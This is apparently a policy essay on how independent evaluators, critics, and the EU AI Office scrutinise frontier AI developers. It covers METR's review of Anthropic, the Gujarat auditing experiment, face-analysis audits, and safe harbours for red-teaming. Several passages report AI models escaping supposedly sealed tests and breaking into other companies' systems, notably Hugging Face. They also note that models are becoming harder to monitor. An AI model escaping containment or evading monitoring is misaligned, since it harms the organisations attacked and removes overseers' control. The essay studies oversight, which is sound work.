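Anthropic also controlled some of what METR could investigate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A check like this might have settled the dispute over OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for superalignment. METR disclosed the change, so the public at least knows that the question about Anthropic remains open.

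METR disclosed its own conflicts too. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It published the criticism anyway, but a less secure organisation might not have.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

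Anthropic had little reason to dislike the main finding, because an independent estimate of a doubling supports Amodei's case for slowing the industry down. METR's criticism of the company's August risk report is therefore a better test of METR's independence.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

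The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but the wording affects how close the company seems to a level that matters under its own policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

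Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. METR's review may have hastened that conclusion, or Anthropic may have been about to reach it anyway.

In an earlier case, METR had a clearer effect on what a company published. METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. METR then wrote an updated review, expecting changes to the public version. It has also published unwelcome findings about OpenAI, including gaps that outside testers found in the company's internal monitoring of AI agents.

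So METR can evidently criticise the companies that give it access. But none of these criticisms stopped a launch, and a developer may tolerate a dispute about wording much more easily than a report that costs it several months of sales.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Researchers have studied auditors' incentives much more rigorously outside AI. The best experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator.

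Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years, and chose about half of the factories at random for a new system, while the rest kept hiring auditors as before. The new system changed several things at once:

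- **Random assignment.** The researchers gave each factory an auditor at random, so an auditor could not win business by being lenient.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of a negotiated fee from the factory.
- **Repeat checks.** Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and took the same measurements again.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks.

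The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the factories that had not hired them, so incentives explained the false reports better than character did.

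The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution readings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would take a factory from the middle of the range to being cleaner than about 58% of the others. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish them.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not say how much each one contributed. For instance, random assignment might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the measurements.

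### What carries over to AI

The basic conflict is the same, because an AI developer can also choose its own examiner and reward a lenient one. The experiment is a reason not to rely on evaluators' good character, since honest people can give way to pressure when their next contract depends on it. But its results don't measure how often AI evaluators mislead the public. Gujarat's auditors competed on price for work that few outsiders read, whereas METR publishes long reports that other researchers examine closely. It would lose much of its influence if they caught it flattering a developer.

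METR also gets its money from sources other than developers, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Changing who pays would therefore make less difference to METR than it did to the auditors in Gujarat, although METR accepts free access and model use from AI companies. It mostly needs developers to give it access. Copying the Gujarat experiment faithfully would require somebody other than the developer to control access as well as fees.

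Donors can have preferences too, and those who fear AI may like alarming findings. METR's judgement that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk is some evidence that it doesn't simply supply such findings. Commercial evaluators have another reason not to offend developers if they hope developers will use their products. Apollo and Transluce, for example, both offer software for monitoring or analysing AI agents.

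Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to treat them as interchangeable, but an expert on biological weapons can't replace one who studies deception in models. If only two organisations can do a particular job, and a rival developer has invested in one of them, there are too few candidates for random selection to be much use. A public body could still choose the evaluator, which would at least stop developers from picking one whose opinions suit them.

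Repeat checks would need to be much more frequent for AI evaluators than for auditors who report many readings. If inspectors recheck one finding in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), while an AI evaluator who publishes two misleading reports has only a 36% chance. With so few reports, somebody would have to recheck nearly all of the important ones.

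It is also much less clear what a recheck should measure for AI than it was in Gujarat, where engineers could put an instrument in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no comparable method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. In Cotra's view, the field first needs more evidence, gathered by people who investigate as scientists do and publish as much as they can.

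Publishing the evidence would also let readers recheck an evaluator's work. If they can see the data and methods, they can judge whether the evaluator was competent or too friendly, and a developer gains less by choosing a lenient one. METR came fairly close to allowing this in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Cotra says a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as someone at METR, although METR kept its prompts and code private. The redactions in the November assessment prevent readers from checking its most important evidence in this way.

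In Gujarat, hundreds of readings just inside the legal limit were strong evidence of manipulation, and the same statistical warning sign could be useful in AI even without a settled standard. Anthropic's 1.97 looks a little like one of those readings, but a single number proves very little, and Anthropic itself gave METR the data behind it. If developers' published figures fell just inside their own thresholds year after year, that would be a good reason to look more closely.

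The experiment also depended on a regulator that could punish factories, which gave them a reason to clean up once it could see their real emissions. An invited AI evaluator usually reports to the developer and the public, neither of which can issue a fine. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation, and a regulator there can act on the results. In most places, though, a more honest report might affect only the developer's reputation.

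### How to make evaluators more independent

A fixed term of access would be one of the easiest improvements to make. A developer could promise METR two years of access and agree to end it early only for a serious breach, such as leaking secrets, after a neutral person had confirmed the breach. METR could then publish a damaging report in the third month without worrying that the developer would cut off its access in response. Developers could offer this immediately, without a new law.

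The rules on redaction need an outside referee, because at present the developer decides what to remove from a report on itself. A retired judge with technical advisers could rule on disputed passages. The full report should also go to a public authority that can protect trade secrets, so that somebody outside the company and the evaluator has read the evidence. The referee would sometimes be too cautious, but would have no financial stake in the developer.

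Evaluators should also choose what to examine. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard sets minimum conditions for independence and access, but it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the staff, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. An evaluator could meet that standard and learn nothing about how a company divides its computing power.

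Bodkin and colleagues propose a stronger examination, in which embedded auditors would pick an important piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and question the people responsible without letting them consult an AI. If nobody could explain how the work was designed and how it behaved, development that relied on it would stop until somebody could. The proposal is untested, and a developer might still appeal against every awkward result. But because the auditors would choose what to examine and the developer would have agreed to the consequence in advance, the developer would lose two of its easiest ways to avoid bad news.

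Money and job prospects can also affect evaluators' independence, particularly at smaller organisations. A common fund would help, as long as a body the developers don't control distributed the money. Evaluators could also agree not to take a job at a company for a year or two after assessing it. A long ban would make recruitment harder in a field that already has too few experts, so a year is probably a reasonable start.

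Having a public body choose the evaluators would do the most to stop developers from seeking out favourable ones, but it would take the longest to arrange, and the officials would need to know which evaluators were competent. Until then, a developer could let a second team examine the same confidential records as the first and publish its own conclusions. Anthropic, for example, could invite a second team to review the redacted evidence behind METR's estimate. If the two teams worked separately and both estimated about two, readers would have less need to trust either.

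An independent evaluator would be about as likely to report a serious problem at a developer that chose it as at one it was assigned to, and repeat checks would confirm its findings equally often in both cases. There are so few frontier developers that collecting enough reports for this comparison would take years. A single case could be persuasive sooner if an evaluator published evidence that a developer's most valuable new model was unsafe to release, a second team confirmed it over the developer's objections, and the first evaluator still got full access to the developer's next model.

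## What critics without inside access have changed

Critics who have no access to a developer don't risk losing it, but the developer is free to ignore them. Companies also rarely admit which complaint changed their minds. The clearest measurement of a critic's influence comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, a simpler product than a frontier model.

### The face-analysis audits

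In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. A good average score can hide large differences between groups, and in two existing photo collections about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. The researchers therefore built a more balanced collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist set the final skin-type labels. The products identified gender correctly 88% to 94% of the time overall, but they were wrong far more often for darker-skinned women.

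The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows each product's error rate.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
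|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | 0.0% |

The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's mistakes in that group fell from about 56 to four, while Amazon made about 85.

This does not prove that the criticism caused the improvement. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Five companies are a small sample, and the named ones were not chosen at random. The fact that the named companies improved most for darker-skinned women also means little, because their software made so few mistakes with lighter-skinned men that it could hardly get better.

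The timing is more persuasive. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii after 189 and 190. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their updates. Amazon had ample money and staff, yet in August 2018 its product was almost as inaccurate for darker-skinned women as IBM's had been a year earlier. Amazon released a new version after the second audit named it. *Saving Face* (2020) compared Amazon and Microsoft with Clarifai, which no published audit had covered, and found notably larger gaps between groups for Clarifai. The audits probably caused much of the improvement, or at least sped it up.

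Neither study was fully independent. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the first came out, and in the second Buolamwini helped to assess the effect of her own work. But the first paper explained how to rebuild the photo collection, so others could repeat the test. IBM ran its own version, counting only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found.

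The companies mainly fixed what the critics had measured. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, matching two photographs of the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. *Two-Face*, a 2021 audit, cites follow-up studies that still found gaps in commercial products. One repair also caused a new problem, because IBM made its data more diverse by building a collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

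IBM left the face-recognition market in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Amazon paused police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. In 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw the feature that guessed gender. The audits gave campaigners and legislators evidence to cite, but the companies stopped selling to the police only when the protests made those sales embarrassing.

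### What has moved frontier developers

Critics of frontier developers seldom have a number they can measure before and after they complain, so it is harder to show what they have achieved. The results since 2025 are mixed.

**Open letters** have had the least visible effect on their own. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI research but, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Two months later, Amodei proposed a plan for pacing the industry and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators. But Amodei had signed the letter, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed staff and managers. The letter looks more like a sign of that alarm than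 a cause of what followed. The White House accord in September contained no mechanism for slowing down together.

The letter may still have made it easier for companies to coordinate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish the "common knowledge" they might need to do so. In the earlier example of two firms that meet repeatedly, each firm would have more reason to hold back if it learned that its rival's senior scientists want the option of slowing down.

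Government orders had a much more direct effect. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its own.

In October more than 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter calling for an international AI regulator. They also wanted the public to learn about AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The White House task force has since planned a system for companies to report such incidents, but the reports would go to the government.

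Critics can achieve more by writing to officials who have legal power over a company. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees and law professors wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have taken OpenAI to court. The letter, which drew publicity, argued that they should stop OpenAI from ending its non-profit parent's control. OpenAI dropped that part of its plan in May, and said it did so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

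**Safety ratings** have led to few traceable changes. In July 2025 the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, and their grades were the same a year later. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy in 2025, but Anthropic had also done so by mid-2026. The index may have contributed to this, but so may California's SB 53, which began to require large developers to give employees a way to report dangers.

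Journalism has been most effective when reporters obtained internal documents. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, so the reporting almost certainly caused the change. But the reporter needed somebody to leak the guidelines, because testing the chatbot could not have uncovered them.

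**Court cases** can force a company to pay as well as explain itself. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. A week later OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and launched them at the end of September. OpenAI said the work was already under way, which may be true, but the lawsuit very probably sped it up.

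In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, by paying $1.5 billion and destroying the files. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was legal, so the case mainly changed how developers may obtain books. Lawsuits also give outsiders a power that other critics lack, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents.

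### What stops outsiders from testing

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the face-analysis products much as an ordinary customer would, but researchers who study language models often have to break the developer's rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven companies and found that the terms of service generally prohibited attempts to get around a model's safeguards. These terms are meant to stop criminals, but safety researchers have to make the same attempts to find out whether the safeguards work.

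A company can close a researcher's account without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of their paper, who had shown that its software reproduced copyrighted images. In its terms, Midjourney warned users whose infringements cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

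These threats influence what researchers study even when nobody carries them out. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder tests to avoid trouble, or shared serious flaws only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with people already in the field, so it leaves out anyone who was too worried to enter it.

The legal risk comes mostly from two American laws, one against computer intrusion and one against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, for instance, the company argued that the newspaper had hacked its product to gather evidence. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also doesn't clearly cover research into bias or harmful advice, which may not involve a security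 flaw.

Critics who do no testing can also face legal pressure. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profit groups that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Encode and the Midas Project denied that he funded them, and Encode's lawyer said OpenAI had also demanded private messages about SB 53, which Encode was supporting. A company has a right to gather evidence for its defence, but answering such a demand can take much of a small organisation's time and money.

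Even a critic with permission to test may lack the necessary data. Critics cannot see other users' conversations with a chatbot the way they can read posts on a social network. Developers rarely disclose their training data, and they can change a model between two tests. An outsider may be unable to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

Confidentiality agreements also keep critics from getting information from former employees. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Within days OpenAI dropped the practice and began releasing former employees from the promise. Few critics have changed a frontier developer's policy so quickly or clearly. Ordinary confidentiality rules can still bind employees, although the EU now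 has an official tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act in confidence.

### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose two promises that developers could make without waiting for a law. Under a **legal safe harbour**, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith. Under a **technical safe harbour**, it would not close their accounts for this testing, and would offer an appeal if it closed one by mistake.

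In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's private data and usually keep the details secret for 90 days so that the company could fix the problem. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, which would make it harder for the company to favour sympathetic ones.

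The proposal protects only people who followed the rules, so a criminal who kept a flaw secret and sold it could not qualify by claiming to be a researcher. It also offers no protection from criminal prosecution, which a company cannot waive.

More than 350 researchers and advocates supported the idea in an open letter in March 2024. A year later, Longpre and other researchers added a plan for standard flaw reports and a system for passing each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw. Companies have adopted some of this:

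- **OpenAI** extended its existing protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety after it read an early draft of the 2024 paper. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear.
- **Anthropic and Meta** had safe harbours for conventional security research in 2024, but each kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.
- **HackerOne**, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if somebody else does.

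Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for such research. HackerOne (2026) presents its standard as a way to remove legal doubt, but adoption is voluntary. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI chooses who joins its testing network, and Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate with it before they publish a flaw.

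A safe harbour is easy to offer, and developers who say they want outside scrutiny have little excuse for refusing one. But it would mainly help critics test public products. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so outside critics could not have tested it even if OpenAI had promised to protect customers' accounts.

### Whether the critics are independent

Many critics depend on people with a stake in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. The institute's AI Safety Index grades both companies. Its reviewers have criticised xAI severely, so there is no sign that either man's ties to the institute improved his company's grade. But the institute would object if an auditor had similar ties to a developer. Dustin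 Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, pays for a large share of AI safety research through the foundation Coefficient Giving.

Academics can also depend on developers for free use of models or a place in a researcher programme. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI makes it easier to get in. A researcher who hopes to be invited again sees much less than an embedded evaluator but has the same reason to be tactful.

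A developer can also gain credit by appearing beside its critics, as Anthropic did when Olah spoke at the presentation of the Pope's encyclical. Bengio faced a similar problem when he addressed the UN Security Council about recent AI incidents, because Altman and Amodei also spoke and he thought their speeches were very similar to his own. If executives repeat a critic's warnings and keep building, the audience may conclude that the companies have the risks under control.

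The record supports the usual reply that critics who talk to companies learn more and make fewer mistakes. Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies about seven weeks' notice, and IBM had improved results ready by the time Buolamwini presented the study. OpenAI changed its policy because Longpre and colleagues showed it a draft. In both cases the critics kept control of what they published and when. Critics give up much more by letting a company edit or delay their work than by meeting with it.

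### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

In October 2026, Bengio (2026) urged more insiders to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned researchers about motivated reasoning, writing that he had played down the risks of AI for years because he wanted to continue the work he loved.

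He accepted that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does". They can test unreleased models and object to a decision before it takes effect. They can also support colleagues who leave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned in September, key employees who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. A company can dismiss one departing researcher as disgruntled more easily than it can dismiss people it still employs.

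Whether a researcher should leave depends largely on who would replace them. Suppose a researcher does safety work worth 10 units a year, and a replacement would do work worth 8. Leaving reduces the company's safety work by only 2 units, so it is worthwhile if the researcher can do more than 2 units of good outside. If the company found no replacement, the researcher would have to do more than 10. If Bengio's appeal succeeds, the second case becomes more likely, because a company that lost dozens of careful people at once would struggle to replace them all. He might answer that some of their work does harm, because it helps the company release models that it should not be building.

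Bengio also has an interest in the answer. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops AI meant to be safe by design, and told his readers that it needs "people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, so it can offer some of them another place to work. It can't employ everyone who might leave, and those who joined it would not see what OpenAI or Anthropic is building.

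Joe Benton (2026) announces in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he is moving to METR, whose evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher who makes such a move is no longer paid by the developer but can still use what they know about how it works. The move also adds to METR's close ties with the people it examines, so Benton would be more convincing as a judge of OpenAI than of his former colleagues at Anthropic.

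## How the EU has enforced its rules since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand a developer's documents without needing an insider to resign or the company to invite it in. Before then, it relied on technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and developers discussed how the companies assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that one important thing would not change on that date, as these dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify.

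Outsiders can see little of what the dialogues achieved, but the clearest sign of cooperation is access to models. In May 2026 OpenAI planned to offer the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and its cybersecurity version, according to Newman and Figueiredo (2026) of the news service MLex. A Commission spokesman, quoted by the American radio station KFGO, said that talks with Anthropic were good but had not reached that stage. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). OpenAI made its offer less than three months before the Commission could fine a company for refusing access, so the approaching deadline may have influenced OpenAI as much as the dialogues did.

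### The requests for information

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", to more than 30 developers. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described two strands, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency.

According to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the safety questions covered how developers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, found the Office very cooperative before August. The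 Office now expects companies to have worked out which rules apply to them, drafted their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or complied in another way.

KIberblick reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal talks with the Office. That is a sensible way to find developers who have ignored the rules, but it means OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had just broken into other organisations, may not have been part of this first formal step. The Commission did not say at the time whether either had received a request.

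By mid-October the AI Office had sent information requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, disclosed this at a summit in Dublin, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered about the break-ins to be insufficient. The requests are a small example of what the power to compel evidence adds to voluntary disclosure.

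In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Google had announced in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test, but the published accounts of these requests mention only OpenAI and Anthropic.

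By 5 December 2026 the Commission had announced no formal evaluation of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, no corrective measure and no fine against a developer of such a model. Regnier warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", and told developers it was high time to get their house in order. In November three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to make sure that evaluations, removal from the market and fines follow the questions. They also want officials to verify the computing power and test results that developers declare.

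Christoph compares this enforcement with that of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. That law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. None of the Commission's early cases led to a fine within a year, and the case against X took two years to produce one. By that standard, four months without a fine under the AI rules is unremarkable. However, the Commission opened its formal case against X within about four months of those duties taking effect, and it has announced no comparable case against an AI developer.

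### Complaints, whistleblowers and a scientific adviser

Outsiders can alert the AI Office to a problem through three channels. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists a complaint tool for citizens and businesses, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI developers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower tool is the oldest and was running by December 2025, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

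These channels should bring in different kinds of information. A bank that builds a service on a model may notice that a new version behaves dangerously, or that the developer never supplied the documents that developers must give their customers. A musician might complain that a developer has no copyright policy. But only a whistleblower is likely to know what an unreleased model did during a test.

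Most of those potential whistleblowers work in the United States and may doubt that European law can protect their jobs if they contact a regulator in Brussels. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information is unlikely to reassure them. The tool could still work well for the companies' European staff and contractors.

The Commission also appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support the testing and evaluation of models, alongside the scientific panel. The Office needs this help because a developer may describe a test accurately in its report and still draw the wrong conclusion. Abate can improve the Office's methods, but the Office needs many more people to apply them.

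### Too few people for too many models

Days before the new powers began, the unit that would evaluate advanced models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives slightly different figures from a Commission official: 145 people in the whole AI Office, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. In late September the *New York Times* put the safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

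The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to funding in the EU's 2027 budget. With the existing safety and compliance teams, that would make 110 people, 50 short of the 160 that Pour Demain recommends by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The real gap is probably larger, because the compliance team also handles other parts of the AI Act, and a 2026 amendment gave the Office more responsibility for products that developers build on their own models.

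METR's autumn study of Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, which gives a rough idea of how much the safety team's 38 people can review. If each of them works 44 weeks a year, the team has 1,672 weeks of work available. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 by May, GPT-5.6 Sol by July and GPT-6 Astra in early September, or about one new model every two months. The table shows the workload if other developers kept up that pace and each release took as much work to review as METR's study did.

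| | Five leading developers | Thirty developers |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 30 | 180 |
| Weeks of work | 840 | 5,040 |
| Share of the safety team's year | 50% | About 300% |

Few of the 30 developers release important models that often, so the second column is an upper limit. The first column may be too low, since METR examined only one question, and the team also has to hold dialogues, read incident reports and prepare legal cases. Outside experts could do some of the evaluations, though Christoph warns that few people are qualified.

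These numbers support the advice of Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI. She estimated that only about 35 people work on enforcement and told Soares that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Under the table's assumptions, the Office could properly review those developers, but not everyone who received a request in August.

### What OpenAI had to report about Hugging Face

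The July break-in at Hugging Face tested the reporting rules before the Commission could enforce them, as its power to impose fines began only on 2 August. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

The duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents had already applied for a year. To make companies less reluctant to report, the Commission stated in guidance on its reporting template that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. Under the Code of Practice, a report on a cybersecurity breach is due within five days. If OpenAI first recognised its own models when Hugging Face made its announcement,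 the deadline was 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the break-in, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so the official presumably meant that OpenAI contacted the Office before publicly admitting its part. The official's remark does not show how long before.

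Brando Benifei, the MEP who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, nevertheless complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026). If the Commission official was right, Benifei was mistaken about the AI Office, but nearly everyone else did learn of the break-in that way. The Commission did not reveal its private contacts until ten days after OpenAI's post, and the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible. A confidential report may help officials to act, but MEPs cannot use it to check whether they have done so.

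### Whether the law covers an escape from a test

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report at all. The AI Act's exemption for research models does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. The developer did not intend to test the model there, but the damage to the victim is the same as if it had.

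Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it, but that future incidents may escape the duty. The argument that OpenAI had to report is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because OpenAI was already selling it in Europe. OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible. If that model had acted alone, the harm to Hugging Face could have been identical, but OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting it.

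The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties last for the whole life of an advanced model, from the start of its main training run. This reading makes sense for safety, since a model can do damage before anyone buys it, but it is harder to reconcile with a law about products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, observes that the Act depends on ideas such as "placing on the market", which may never happen to a research model. Legislators could remove the doubt by requiring developers to report any serious harm their models cause outside the company, whether or not those models are for sale.

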